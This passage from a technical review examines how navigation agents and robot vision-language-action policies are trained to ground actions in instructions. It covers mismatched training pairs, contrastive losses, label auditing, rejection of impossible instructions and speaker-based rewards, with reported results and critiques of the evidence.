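| Instruction only | 70.4% |
| Both | 73.7% |

Adding instruction edits to path edits raised the AUC by 4.3 percentage points, although instruction edits alone added only 0.7. Training on viewpoint swaps alone gave 72.1%, more than all three path edits together, which suggests that differences of two or three points may be noise. The ablation gives some support for combining the two kinds of edit, but it can't show which kind is better.

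Training on one kind of instruction edit barely helped with the other two. Training on direction swaps raised the AUC for detecting them from 71.1% to 89.0%, but it raised the AUC for entity swaps only from 71.0% to 72.0% and left the AUC for phrase swaps at about 71%. The model seems to have learned something specific to each kind of instruction edit. Training on some path edits did help with others. Training on random walks alone raised the AUC for viewpoint swaps from 65.3% to 81.7%, and training on viewpoint swaps alone raised the AUC for random walks from 84.9% to 94.6%.

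### Edits that leave the instruction true, and edits that show

An edited instruction can still be correct, which makes it a false negative. If the sofa in the sample route stands beside the stairs, "Wait by the sofa" leads to the right place, but training penalises the model for accepting it. When Zhao and colleagues asked people to follow edited instructions in the simulator, they reached the goal in 58.9% of attempts after direction swaps, 51.3% after entity swaps and 62.6% after phrase swaps, compared with 75.1% for the original instructions. Many supposed mismatches were therefore good enough to follow, although these figures don't show how many were still true, because people can work around a mistake. The 5-metre rule partly guards against false negatives among paths, but there is no equally simple rule for edited instructions.

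Edits can also be visible in the text itself. Let m be whether a pair matches and p be the path. A model needs both inputs if neither predicts m alone, which means that I(m; ℓ) = 0 and I(m; p) = 0. Shuffling existing instructions among existing paths satisfies both conditions, because each instruction and each path is equally common among matches and mismatches. Editing breaks this balance, because a phrase such as "Exit the sofa", or a sentence that occurs twice, will appear almost only among mismatches. I(m; ℓ) is then above zero, and the model can reject the pair without using the path. Random mismatches avoid this problem but are easier to detect than edited ones.

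The results of Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model's skill at detecting edited instructions is a poor guide to its skill at judging unedited ones. When trained only to classify pairs as matched or mismatched, their model detected the three instruction edits with AUCs of 84% to 91%, but it reached only 59.2% on unedited instructions. Adding a contrastive loss, which compares each instruction with many paths at once, lowered the scores on edits to between 80% and 84% and raised the score on unedited instructions to 68.3%. A text-only model would show how much of the edit detection came from the wording, but their main comparison doesn't include one. A model could also do fairly well on the unedited instructions by recognising which ones people had written.

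Collecting mistakes that an agent actually makes avoids the need for artificial edits. *Improving Vision-and-Language Navigation with Image-Text Pairs from the Web* (2020) takes up to 30 candidate paths per instruction from an existing agent and labels each one by whether it succeeds. The matching model must pick the one successful path out of four. The unsuccessful paths often contain a meaningful error because the agent was trying to follow the instruction.

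### Searching for the most confusing images

Those candidate paths can still be very different from the correct one. Song, Gianni and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Alignment in Vision-and-Language Navigation through Bayesian Optimization*, replaced only a few images along the correct path, and used a search to decide which. Bayesian optimisation is a method for finding good settings in few trials by using earlier results to choose what to try next. The procedure alternates between search and training:

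1. The optimiser proposes a mask that marks which images in the path to replace.
2. The program puts images from a different room in those positions.
3. A copy of the matching model scores the altered path. The higher its loss, the better the mask.
4. After several rounds, the best masks produce new mismatches, and the main model trains on them along with the usual ones.
5. The copy takes on the main model's weights only at intervals, so that the search doesn't chase a rapidly changing target.

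On a subset of R2R, the baseline chose a successful path for 51.4% of instructions in unseen buildings. Replacing images at random gave 50.1%, while optimising the choice of images gave 56.5% after five rounds of search. In one configuration, replacement images from the same room gave 51.0%, slightly below the baseline, and images from another room gave 52.4%, slightly above it. Song and colleagues suggest that same-room images leave the altered path too similar to the original to be informative. False negatives are another possible explanation, because an instruction may still match the path after one view of a room replaces another.

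The benefit nearly disappeared on the full dataset, where success rose from 66.7% to 67.7%. With about 2,350 validation instructions, one percentage point is about the size of the sampling error. These scores also measure choosing among finished paths, which is easier than navigating. When Song and colleagues used the model inside an agent that chooses its own steps, success in unseen buildings was 61%, compared with 59% for a similar agent with different pretrained weights. The difference in pretraining could explain that gain.

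*StratXplore* (2024) trains the agent itself on altered paths. It adds a detour to a correct path, reconnects the detour to that path by the shortest route, and trains the agent to predict which parts deviate from the instruction. This gives the agent a signal about mistakes, which it would not get from imitating correct paths alone.

### Removing mislabelled demonstrations

A matching model can also remove bad training data. Huang and colleagues used theirs to rank instructions that a speaker model had generated for R2R. An agent trained only on the human-written pairs succeeded in 32.1% of episodes in unseen buildings. Adding the best-ranked 1% of the generated pairs raised this to 35.2%, close to the 36.0% reached by adding all of them. But they didn't test adding a random 1% instead. When they trained agents on generated pairs alone, the success rate was 22.1% with a random 1% and 20.4%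 with the best-ranked 1%, probably because the random sample was more varied. Zhao and colleagues later found that pairs ranked by their own model consistently beat random samples of the same size.

Robot datasets also contain wrong labels, such as a video of an arm opening an oven with the instruction "close the oven". Holk, Takanami and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Instruction—Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations*, look for them without training on artificial mismatches. Their audit assumes that most labels are right and that the dataset has a fixed list of tasks. It converts each camera's recording, and the record of the arm's movements, into numerical vectors. For each of these sources k, it estimates a probability pₖ(y) that the demonstration shows task y. The estimate draws on the labels of the 30 most similar recordings and on the distance to the average recording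 of each task. The audit then combines the sources:

p(y) ∝ ∏ₖ pₖ(y)^rₖ, where rₖ = 1 − H(pₖ) / log C

Here C is the number of tasks and H(pₖ) is the entropy of the estimate. If a camera's view is blocked and it gives every task the same probability, it has rₖ = 0 and is ignored, while a completely certain source has rₖ = 1. If the most probable task differs from the label, the audit flags the demonstration.

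Holk and colleagues gave 30% of the LIBERO demonstrations wrong labels, then trained a small VLA from scratch with and without the flagged demonstrations. The table shows success rates averaged over three training runs. In the last row, the layout stays the same but the instruction names a different object than usual.

| Test | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO Goal | 58.7% | 77.5% |
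| LIBERO Spatial | 70.3% | 76.7% |
| LIBERO Long | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| LIBERO Object | 86.2% | 83.2% |
| Object, changed instruction | 15.0% | 30.9% |

The 95% confidence intervals overlap except in Goal and the changed-instruction test. This fits the earlier results with masked instructions. Wrong labels greatly reduce performance in Goal, where the policy needs the instruction, but a policy that ignores instructions in Long or Object loses little performance.

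But the ordinary Object score doesn't show how filtering affects instruction sensitivity. With changed instructions, the policy trained on unfiltered data grasped the usual object in 40.3% of episodes and the named one in 28.3%. After filtering, the figures were 14.3% and 41.4%. Wrong labels make the instruction a less reliable guide than the scene, so the policy is more likely to learn the scene shortcut. An older method for finding label errors did about as well on this test (30.8% success), so the improvement doesn't depend on the new audit. Holk and colleagues don't report a policy trained on the original labels, so we can't tell how much of the damage filtering repaired. The benefit would also be smaller in a dataset with fewer errors than the 30% they introduced.

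Correcting a demonstration's label can be better than discarding the demonstration, because the movement is still useful. In 80 trials on a real robot that had to focus on, approach, pick up and place objects, the policy succeeded 73.8% of the time when trained on the noisy labels, 78.8% after filtering out demonstrations, and 90.0% after relabelling them. The first two results are too close to distinguish. For placing, the hardest stage, filtering lowered success from 50% to 40%, while relabelling raised it to 65%.

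### Teaching the agent to object

So far the mismatch has been an error in the data, but users also give instructions that don't fit the scene. An agent that relies on the scene shortcut will carry out its usual task anyway, so training it to reject such instructions could make it check them against what it sees. *VLN-NF* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds a navigation dataset for this purpose from REVERIE, whose instructions ask the agent to find an object in a particular room. A language model replaces the object with a plausible one that isn't on the room's list of objects. An object detector then searches every panorama of the room, and if it finds the new object, the language model picks another. A manual check of 5% of the pairs found errors in fewer than 2%. This verification largely solves the false-negative problem that affects unchecked word swaps.

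Each altered instruction has an original counterpart with the same starting point and target room. The agent must reach the room, look around, and then either identify the object or output NOT-FOUND. The main score, REV-SPL, averages the following product over all episodes:

Sʳ · Sᵈ · C · min(p, ℓ) / max(p, ℓ)

In this formula, Sʳ is 1 if the agent reaches the room, and Sᵈ is 1 if its final decision is correct. C is the share of the room's objects the agent saw, p is the length of its search, and ℓ is the length of a reference search. An agent loses half the score if it searches half as far or twice as far as the reference.

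Su and colleagues compared existing agents with their own system, ROAM. ROAM uses a trained navigator to reach the room, then searches it with a language model and an object detector. DUET is a navigation agent trained by imitation, and they added NOT-FOUND to its options. MapGPT uses a language model to plan on a map it builds along the way. The results are for unseen buildings. The third column is the second divided by the first.

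| Agent | Reached the room | Reached it and decided correctly | Correct once in the room | REV-SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUET | 53.8% | 33.8% | 63% | 4.2% |
| MapGPT | 30.0% | 14.0% | 47% | 3.2% |
| ROAM with GPT-3.5 | 58.6% | 37.6% | 64% | 6.1% |
| ROAM with GPT-4o | 62.6% | 41.4% | 66% | 5.6% |

Half of the instructions name an absent object, so always giving the same answer would be right about half the time. Even the best agent in the table was right in only about two thirds of the episodes in which it reached the room. ROAM improved on DUET mainly by finding the room more often and searching it more thoroughly, and was hardly better at deciding whether the object was there. The REV-SPL scores are very low partly because the search lengths differed greatly from the reference.

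Su and colleagues warn that imitation can make an agent give up too early, since the demonstrations contain no clear sign that a search is complete. In the cases they examined where ROAM with GPT-3.5 wrongly reported that an object was missing, it had failed to reach the right room 55.7% of the time and failed to recognise the object another 31.0% of the time. The artefact problem may also return, because a language model wrote every impossible instruction while the possible ones are the originals, so a trained agent could learn to recognise the rewriting. They include no instruction-only baseline to check for this.

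*Do What?* (Hsieh et al., 2025) introduces *IVA* (Instruct, Verify and Act), a VLA for robot arms that can reply in words as well as move. Hsieh and colleagues trained it on paired instructions with true and false premises, where a false premise refers to an object or condition absent from the scene. IVA first checks whether it can carry out the request. If it can't, it explains the problem or proposes an alternative, then acts on a valid instruction. Hsieh and colleagues report that IVA improved detection of false premises by 97.56% over baselines, and successful responses to them by 50.78%. The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because an ordinary VLA outputs only movements, so it cannot say that an object is missing. The second is more informative, since a successful response requires more than a refusal.

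When a policy that can't object in words fails to follow an impossible instruction, the failure may look like a refusal. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) therefore pairs each impossible instruction with a possible version of the same task, run from the same starting state. It counts a failure as evidence of refusal only if the policy can do the possible version and also stops behaving as though it were attempting the original task. Otherwise, an arm that reached for the usual object and dropped it would appear to have noticed that the instruction was impossible.

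Learning to reject one kind of mismatch may not help with another. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes a vision-language model fine-tuned on 12,000 examples, half of which contained false premises about valid images. After fine-tuning, the model's rate of unfounded answers to valid questions about invalid images rose from 0.447 to 0.739. This result comes from a single training run of a model that answers questions instead of controlling a robot, but it resembles the poor transfer between instruction edits that Zhao and colleagues found in navigation.

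## What does contrastive pretraining on instructions and paths add?

A matching model can judge whether an instruction fits a path, but it doesn't choose actions. Contrastive training teaches the agent itself to make this comparison, by training its instruction and path encoders to give matching pairs similar vectors and mismatched pairs different ones. The hope is that the agent will then act on the difference. The evidence is better for robot arms than for navigation agents. Navigation agents of 2020 and 2021 often reached their goals more reliably after such training, but the experiments didn't test whether they had become more sensitive to their instructions.

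### The InfoNCE loss

Most of these methods use a loss called InfoNCE or a close relative. The model scores one matching pair and k mismatched ones, and the loss is

L = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σᵢ exp(sᵢ/τ)) ]

Here s⁺ is the score of the matching pair, sᵢ is the score of mismatched pair i, and log is the natural logarithm. The score is often the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A lower temperature τ makes differences in scores count more. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the matching pair among the k + 1 pairs.

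Suppose τ is 1, the matching path scores 2, and three wrong paths score 1, 0 and 0. The matching path gets a probability of 7.39/12.11, or 0.61, and the loss is about 0.49. If the hardest wrong path's score rises from 1 to 2, the probability falls to 0.44 and the loss rises to about 0.82.

The derivative of L with respect to sᵢ is pᵢ/τ, where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to wrong path i. With the original scores, the derivative is 0.22 for the hardest wrong path and 0.08 for each of the others, so the hardest path supplies 58% of the gradient on the negatives. When the hardest path's score rises to 2, its share rises to 79%. A model that already rejects easy mismatches learns little more from them, which is why researchers work to build hard ones.

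It also matters where the mismatches come from. Let v be the starting scene and g the place or state where the path ends. Together they carry this much information about the instruction ℓ:

I(ℓ; v, g) = I(ℓ; v) + I(ℓ; g | v)

If the wrong paths come from other buildings, the model can lower its loss using only the information the instruction shares with the scene, I(ℓ; v). For example, it can match "wait by the piano" to a path by ruling out houses without a piano. If all the candidate paths start in the same scene, v doesn't distinguish them, so the model has to connect the words with where each path goes.

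### Ranking candidate paths

Majumdar and colleagues trained VLN-BERT, the model in *Improving Vision-and-Language Navigation with Image-Text Pairs from the Web*, to pick the one successful path out of four, which amounts to InfoNCE with k = 3. Before this ranking stage, they pretrained it on text, then on captioned images from the web, and finally on R2R pairs with some words and image regions hidden for the model to fill in.

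In *Airbert*, Guhur, Tapaswi and colleagues (2021) kept this design and added 1.4 million photographs and 0.7 million captions from Airbnb listings. They joined several photographs of a home into a mock path and turned the captions into a mock instruction. They also added a shuffled-order task, in which the model must distinguish a correctly aligned pair from copies with the images or captions reordered. The loss for this task has the same form as InfoNCE. Every copy contains the same rooms and words, so the model can't solve the task by checking which objects appear.

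The table shows how often the chosen path ended at the goal in R2R.

| Training | Familiar buildings | Unseen buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking only | 37.6% | 30.5% |
| Text, then ranking | 58.7% | 45.2% |
| Text and web images, then ranking | 62.2% | 49.6% |
| Text and R2R pairs, then ranking | 63.8% | 50.0% |
| All three, then ranking (VLN-BERT) | 70.2% | 59.3% |
| Rental photographs added | 73.2% | 64.2% |
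| Shuffled order added in pretraining | 73.6% | 66.5% |
| Shuffled order also in fine-tuning | 74.7% | 66.9% |
| Generated R2R instructions also added (Airbert) | 73.8% | 68.7% |

Every row includes ranking, so most of the improvement comes from the pretraining data. Without pretraining, the ranking model chose a successful path for 30.5% of instructions in unseen buildings, while the first choice of the agent that proposed the candidates succeeded for 52.4%. The shuffled-order task added 2.3 percentage points in pretraining and 0.4 in fine-tuning, compared with 5 points from the photographs.

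A separate comparison supports the argument about hard negatives. When Guhur and colleagues gave VLN-BERT two more unsuccessful paths per instruction, its success rate in unseen buildings stayed at 59.1%. Adding two shuffled paths instead raised it to 62.0%, and adding two instructions with replaced keywords raised it to 61.6%. However, a shuffled R2R path jumps between rooms that aren't next to each other, so the model may be able to reject it without using the instruction.

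Guhur and colleagues also tested how sensitive the score is to changes in wording by having the models pick the original instruction from a set that included ten altered versions. In unseen buildings, Airbert picked correctly 61.1% of the time when the edits swapped two noun phrases, compared with 52.3% for VLN-BERT. When the edits exchanged left and right, Airbert was correct 49.8% of the time and VLN-BERT 45.3%. Random guessing would give 9.1%. Airbert was better at detecting changed words, but it still chose the wrong instruction about half the time when only directions differed.

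These results are from early in the field and describe a model that ranks finished routes in buildings it has already explored. VLN-BERT contributed to a 73% success rate on the R2R test buildings, but the SPL was only 0.01 because the official score counted the exploration, about 687 metres per instruction. On REVERIE, an agent that chooses its own steps had a 27.9% success rate in unseen validation buildings when it started from Airbert, against 25.5% when it started from VLN-BERT. The gap was wider on the test buildings, at 30.3% against 23.6%. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the shuffled-order task from that of the photographs.

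### Contrastive losses inside a navigation agent

Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Instruction-Trajectory Learning for Vision-Language Navigation*, added contrastive losses to agents that choose their own steps. Their method, CITL, has a coarse loss for whole paths and whole instructions and a fine loss for parts of an instruction. Despite the name, the losses compare paths with paths and instructions with instructions:

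- For paths, a positive example has the same endpoints as the reference path and at most 1.2 times as many steps. A negative has the same endpoints but at least 1.4 times as many steps, or comes from another example.
- For instructions, a positive is a reworded version, made by substituting synonyms, letting a language model insert or replace words, or translating the text into another language and back. A negative has its parts shuffled or repeated, or comes from another example.
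- For sub-instructions, neighbouring parts of the same instruction are positives, while more distant parts and parts of other instructions are negatives.

Some of these choices could make the agent less sensitive to instructions. If a language model replaces "left" with "right", it produces a false positive, which trains the agent to treat opposite instructions as equivalent. The fine loss gives adjacent steps similar vectors even when they require different actions, such as "turn left" and "climb the stairs".

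CITL then selects and reweights the examples by their cosine similarity to the example being compared. Suppose two positives have similarities of 0.8 and 0.6. With the margin of 0.25 that Liang and colleagues used, CITL keeps only negatives between 0.35 and 0.75. It drops a negative at 0.1 as too easy, and one at 0.9 as probably a false negative. A negative at 0.7 gets a weight of 0.95, while one at 0.5 gets 0.75. Less similar positives also get more weight.

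Without generated training instructions, the baseline succeeded in 57.2% of episodes in R2R's unseen buildings. Adding the path loss alone raised this to 60.9%, the instruction loss alone to 61.0%, and the sub-instruction loss alone to 58.2%. Adding all three raised it to 62.1%. A path loss using ordinary InfoNCE and a memory of earlier examples did not improve SPL, which was 52.6 compared with 52.9 for the baseline. Selecting hard examples raised SPL to 54.1, and the full reweighting raised it to 55.5.

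R4R joins R2R routes end to end, and RxR has longer instructions. On these two datasets, Liang and colleagues compared only agents with and without the whole method. The table gives success rates for these comparisons and for the main R2R comparison. EnvDrop is an older recurrent agent, and RecBERT is a stronger transformer-based one.

| Dataset and agent | Familiar, without and with CITL | Unseen, without and with CITL |
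|---|---|---|
| R2R, EnvDrop | 62%, 70% | 52%, 52% |
| R2R, RecBERT | 72%, 75% | 63%, 63% |
| R4R, RecBERT | 60.5%, 66.8% | 41.2%, 44.4% |
| RxR, RecBERT | – | 44.9%, 47.2% |

EnvDrop improved by eight points in familiar buildings but did not improve in the unseen validation buildings, though it gained three points on the separate test set. This looks more like better memory of the training buildings than better use of language. On R4R, success in unseen buildings rose by 3.2 points, but nDTW, which measures how closely the agent follows the described route, rose only from 36.8 to 37.4. Liang and colleagues did not test whether the agent acts differently when given a different instruction from the same starting point.

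### Why the action head can ignore a good representation

Most contrastive methods train an encoder with weights φ, which turns the instruction into a vector, and an action head with weights θ, which turns that vector and the image into movement. The total loss is

L(φ, θ) = L_imitation(φ, θ) + λ · L_contrastive(φ)

where λ sets the strength of the contrastive term. That term doesn't contain θ, so its gradient with respect to the action head is zero. The head learns only from imitation, so it can still neglect the vector when the scene predicts the task, however well the vector separates one instruction from another. Contrastive training can still help indirectly, because a head that does need the instruction can learn more easily from well-separated vectors.

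*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) points out that the action modules of π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 receive the image and instruction only through the vision-language backbone. The arm therefore can't use a distinction that the backbone loses. A good representation is necessary but not sufficient. In *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment*, Dalal, Patel and colleagues (2026) note that a VLA's language output can predict "left" while its action head moves the arm right.

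To show that contrastive training made the policy itself more sensitive to instructions, an experiment has to run the agent from the same starting scene with each of at least two feasible instructions and record which object or direction it chooses. A change in behaviour isn't enough, because the agent may respond to a new instruction with the wrong action, as Chen and colleagues observed. *When Vision Overrides Language* therefore scores the choice of target separately from task success.

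The comparison agent also needs the same training data. Chen and colleagues paired demonstrations that had the same instruction but required different actions, and trained on both in one update. Most of the improvement on tests with swapped object positions came from the added demonstrations. Training on each pair together, instead of sampling the same demonstrations independently, added 2 to 5 points on three of the four suites.

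### Matching an instruction to a change in the scene

The final image of a robot recording shows what the arm achieved, even if nobody wrote an instruction for it. Myers, He and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Representations for Instruction Following*, used this to train an arm on 7,000 recordings with instructions and 47,000 without. Their method, GRIF, computes a task vector z with either of two encoders, f(ℓ) from the instruction or h(s₀, g) from the starting image s₀ and the goal image g. The InfoNCE loss makes the two vectors similar when they describe the same task. The second encoder needs both images because an instruction such as "move the metal pan to the left" describes a change, which the goal image alone doesn't show.

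The policy then learns to act from the current image and z, which is taken from the images when there is no instruction. Recordings from the same scene can end in many different ways, so using z helps the action head predict the right actions. Once the head depends on z to reach a goal, an instruction with a similar vector can replace the goal image.

Myers and colleagues also trained the encoders on mismatches from the same scene. They took half of each training batch from recordings in storage order, which keeps recordings of one scene together. They explain that with ordinary random batches, the encoders would only learn to tell tasks apart by the objects in view.

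The evaluation of GRIF used 15 instructions that were absent from the labelled data. Eight of them shared a scene with a knife, a bell pepper, a towel and a pot. The arm attempted each instruction ten times. The totals below sum the results for the individual tasks.

| Version | Successes in 80 attempts |
|---|---|
| GRIF with frozen encoders | 59 |
| GRIF, image encoder trained along with the policy | 57 |
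| No contrastive loss, encoders trained with the policy | 33 |
| Instruction matched to the goal image alone | 33 |
| Only recordings with instructions | 38 |
| No pretrained CLIP weights | 6 |

A policy that always did the same thing could satisfy only one or two of the eight instructions, so it would succeed in perhaps 20 attempts at most. GRIF clearly used the instruction, and removing the contrastive loss reduced its successes by 26. The version without that loss also differed in training its encoders along with the policy, but the 57 successes in the second row suggest that this was not the main cause of the drop. Even with the loss, the arm almost always failed without weights from CLIP, a model pretrained contrastively on images and captions from the web.

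Among the studies here, GRIF gives the strongest evidence that contrastive alignment can change a policy's response to instructions. Myers and colleagues describe weaker methods reaching for the wrong object or drifting into another task, but they count only successes. They also write that matching instructions to the goal image alone "fails almost completely", which seems inconsistent with its 33 successes in 80 attempts.

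In their test of the representation, the correct pair of images was among the five closest to the instruction, out of 256, for 86% of instructions. If those images came from many scenes, recognising the objects would have ruled out most of the wrong answers, so this figure can't replace a test of the policy. *Temporal Representation Alignment* (2025) extends GRIF with a second contrastive loss that links each state to later states in the same recording.

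### Contrasting actions under right and wrong instructions

GRIF's contrastive loss compares instructions with images and leaves out actions. Several methods from 2026 include actions, but this does not always train the policy to follow instructions. *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (2026) trains a separate verifier to match images, instructions and actions. The verifier ranks candidate actions while the robot is running, which may improve the choice of action but does not change the policy. *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026) also trains a separate matching model.

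*High-Fidelity One-Step Generative Visuomotor Policy* (2026) uses a contrastive loss to push the policy's output away from the movement recorded for another example in the batch. But the loss treats the other examples as non-matching scenes, so the policy can satisfy it by recognising the scene.

Kondoh, Ota and colleagues (2026), in *CounterAlign*, come closer to contrasting the right and wrong instruction for an action. They use classifiers instead of InfoNCE, and training has four parts:

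1. A relabelling classifier, D_rel, learns to distinguish a demonstrated action with its own instruction from the same action with a different instruction. It also sees replaced actions. The replacements are neither very similar to the originals nor very different from them.
2. A second classifier, D_adv, learns to distinguish demonstrated actions from those the policy generates.
3. The two scores form a reward, r = (1 − w) log D_adv + w log D_rel, where w sets their relative importance.
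4. A critic uses the rewards to estimate A, how much better a demonstrated action is than expected. The policy then imitates that action with weight exp(βA), where β controls the strength of the weighting.

This is offline reinforcement learning, which learns from rewards on existing recordings without new attempts by the robot. The mismatches do affect the action head, because the weight multiplies the imitation loss. Kondoh and colleagues tested several versions, starting from π0.5, on LIBERO-PRO. The table shows their success rates averaged over the four suites, and each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

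| Training | Changed task | Moved objects |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 24.8% | 26.8% |
| Offline reinforcement learning without mismatches | 31.3% | 37.5% |
| Mismatched instructions and actions added | 31.8% | 38.8% |
| Penalty for overconfident classification added | 35.8% | 41.0% |
| Possibly valid mismatches treated as unlabelled | 40.5% | 37.5% |
| Relabelled instructions also given to the critic (CounterAlign) | 41.0% | 40.8% |

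Reinforcement learning without mismatches accounted for most of the improvement when objects moved. For changed tasks, the mismatches and their safeguards contributed about ten of the 16 points gained. Adding mismatches without the safeguards had almost no effect, probably because another task's instruction or action may still be partly correct. Also giving relabelled examples directly to the policy lowered the average on changed tasks to 36.3%.

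The policy in CounterAlign still imitates only correct demonstrations, so the weights cannot make up for scenes that have a single task. This fits the large improvement in Goal, where tasks share a layout. Success on changed tasks there rose from 29% without mismatches to 46% with the full method. But success in Long also rose, from 14% to 29%, so the number of tasks per scene doesn't fully explain the improvement.

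This is good evidence that such training can improve performance when instructions change, because of the comparison without mismatches. The size of the effect is less certain, because the baseline results differ between papers. Kondoh and colleagues measured 10% to 55% success for the π0.5 baseline on changed tasks, while Xu and colleagues had reported no more than 1% for π0.5 on three of the same suites. Kondoh and colleagues report only success, and in their real-robot tests they moved the objects but didn't swap the instructions.

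## Does predicting the instruction or the progress made tie actions to words?

In contrastive training, a model learns to pick the right instruction from several. A harder task is to write the instruction from the path alone. If a speaker model can do this, the agent has presumably done what the instruction described. Between 2018 and 2022, navigation researchers used this idea as a training signal. They also trained agents to estimate how much of the route they had completed, and trained followers and speakers to check each other. Success rates rose, but in the ablations most of the improvement came from other changes, such as comparing several routes before choosing one. Few of the experiments rule out the possibility that models did well on these extra tasks by using shortcuts.

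### What reconstruction measures

Let τ be a path, meaning the images the agent saw and the actions it took. Let q(ℓ | τ) be the probability that a speaker model gives to the instruction ℓ after seeing the path. The mutual information between instruction and path is

I(ℓ; τ) = H(ℓ) − H(ℓ | τ)

Nobody knows the true distribution p(ℓ | τ), so the speaker has to stand in for it. Its average log-probability for the correct instruction is

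E[log q(ℓ | τ)] = −H(ℓ | τ) − E[KL(p(ℓ | τ) ‖ q(ℓ | τ))]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from p and is never negative. Dropping it gives a lower bound:

I(ℓ; τ) ≥ H(ℓ) + E[log q(ℓ | τ)]

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) proves this result, the Barber–Agakov bound, and shows that the two sides are equal only if the speaker's distribution matches the true distribution. *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives the same bound for paths and task labels.

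The effect on the agent depends on where the paths come from. With recorded demonstrations, I(ℓ; τ) is fixed, so training the speaker only improves the estimate of it. If the agent produces the paths itself and receives log q(ℓ | τ) as a reward, it can raise the bound by acting in ways that reveal the instruction.

But, as in contrastive training, the starting scene v may give the instruction away. The information again splits in two,

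I(ℓ; τ) = I(ℓ; v) + I(ℓ; τ | v)

and only the second term depends on what the agent did. Suppose there are four equally common instructions, so that H(ℓ) is 2 bits. If each instruction has its own room, the speaker can identify it from the first image, and the bound reaches 2 bits even if the agent never moves. If all four share a room, the speaker needs to see where the agent goes.

*Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015) uses a form of the bound that takes the starting state as known. Applied to instructions, it becomes

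I(ℓ; τ | v) ≥ H(ℓ | v) + E[log q(ℓ | τ)]

The log-probability term hasn't changed, so the same reconstruction score can correspond to 2 bits of information or none, depending on H(ℓ | v). A natural control is a second speaker that sees only the starting scene. The difference between the full speaker's score and the control's estimates how much information the agent's behaviour adds about the instruction. LangForce includes a similar comparison in its training objective.

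### Using a speaker to choose and reward routes

Fried, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Speaker-Follower Models for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, trained a speaker and an instruction-following agent on the human-written R2R pairs. The speaker generated extra training data, but it also helped at test time:

1. The follower searches the building and proposes up to 40 routes.
2. The speaker computes the probability of the actual instruction for each route r.
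3. The system picks the route with the highest value of q(ℓ | r)^0.95 · π(r | ℓ)^0.05, where π is the follower's own probability.

In one early version of the agent, choosing among the candidates by the follower's score gave a success rate of 49.0% in familiar buildings and 30.5% in unseen ones. Choosing by the speaker's score raised these to 57.2% and 39.3%. These success rates are now out of date, but the comparison still isolates the effect of the scoring rule because nothing else changed.

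The scene objection matters little here because all the candidate routes start in the same place, so whatever the speaker infers from the starting scene helps every route equally. The speaker's score also avoids a bias in the follower's. By Bayes' rule, the follower's π(r | ℓ) is proportional to p(ℓ | r) · p(r), so a follower tends to give higher scores to routes that were common in training, whatever the instruction. The speaker's score leaves out p(r).

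However, this selection doesn't change the follower, and it requires exploring many routes. Under the rules of the official R2R challenge, the system travelled 1,257 metres per instruction, compared with about 12 metres for a person.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforced Cross-Modal Matching and Self-Supervised Imitation Learning for Vision-Language Navigation*, moved the speaker into training. They trained a "matching critic" to reconstruct instructions from human demonstrations, froze it, and used the probability it gave the instruction as a reward. The agent also earned rewards for approaching the goal and for stopping near it. Because the agent generates the paths, the bound now applies to its own behaviour. The reward doesn't exactly match the bound, which contains a log-probability rather than a probability adjusted for instruction length.

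If the critic looked only at the starting scene, every path from there would earn the same reward. Adding a constant to the reward leaves the average policy gradient unchanged, so this reward would neither mislead the agent nor teach it anything about the instruction. The main experiments don't include such a critic.

Removing the critic's reward lowered success in unseen buildings from 42.5% to 40.6% and barely changed it in familiar ones (67.4% to 67.6%). Each rate has a sampling error of roughly one percentage point, so the benefit is uncertain. The critic can also give a high reward to a path that fails. In two examples that Wang, Huang and colleagues selected for their high rewards, it gave 0.53 to a path that reached the goal and 0.54 to one that stopped 5.5 metres away because the agent did not recognise the laundry room.

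The critic seemed more useful for selecting paths. When the agent made several attempts at each instruction in the unseen buildings and imitated the one the critic scored highest, its success rate there rose to 61.3%. But this agent had practised in the test buildings, and the comparison doesn't include an agent that imitated randomly chosen attempts.

### Predicting how much of the route is complete

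An agent that follows a route description needs to know which part comes next. *Self-Monitoring Navigation Agent via Auxiliary Progress Estimation* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the Self-Monitoring agent, which uses an attention mechanism to give each word of the instruction a weight at every step. A small network called the progress monitor uses these weights and the agent's visual memory to predict how close the agent is to the goal. If the agent is near the goal but its attention is still on the opening sentence, the prediction will probably be wrong, and training to reduce that error should move the attention to later parts of the instruction.

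The target yₜ is 0 at the start, rises to 1 near the goal, and falls below 0 if the agent moves further away than where it began. With p̂ₜ as the monitor's estimate and aₜ* as the correct action, the loss is

L = −λ Σ log π(aₜ*) + (1 − λ) Σ (yₜ − p̂ₜ)²

where λ is 0.5. (The paper prints a minus sign before the second term, which must be a mistake, since minimising that loss would reward bad estimates.) If the agent started 10 metres from the goal and is now 4 metres away, yₜ is 0.6, and an estimate of 0.5 adds 0.005 to the loss.

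The agent can also use the monitor at test time. It can step back whenever the monitor's progress estimate falls, or use a beam search that keeps several partial routes and ranks them by action probability multiplied by estimated progress. The table gives success rates for agents trained without synthetic data.

| Procedure at test time | Use of the monitor | Familiar buildings | Unseen buildings |
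|---|---|---|---|
| Take the most probable action | None | 65% | 42% |
| Take the most probable action | Training only | 63% | 44% |
| Step back when the estimate falls | Training and test | 65% | 46% |
| Beam search | None | 66% | 49% |
| Beam search | Training and test | 70% | 57% |

Training with the monitor raised success by two points in unseen buildings and lowered it by two in familiar ones, but both changes could be noise. As with the speaker, the clear gain came from comparing routes at test time.

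### Combining the signals in AuxRN

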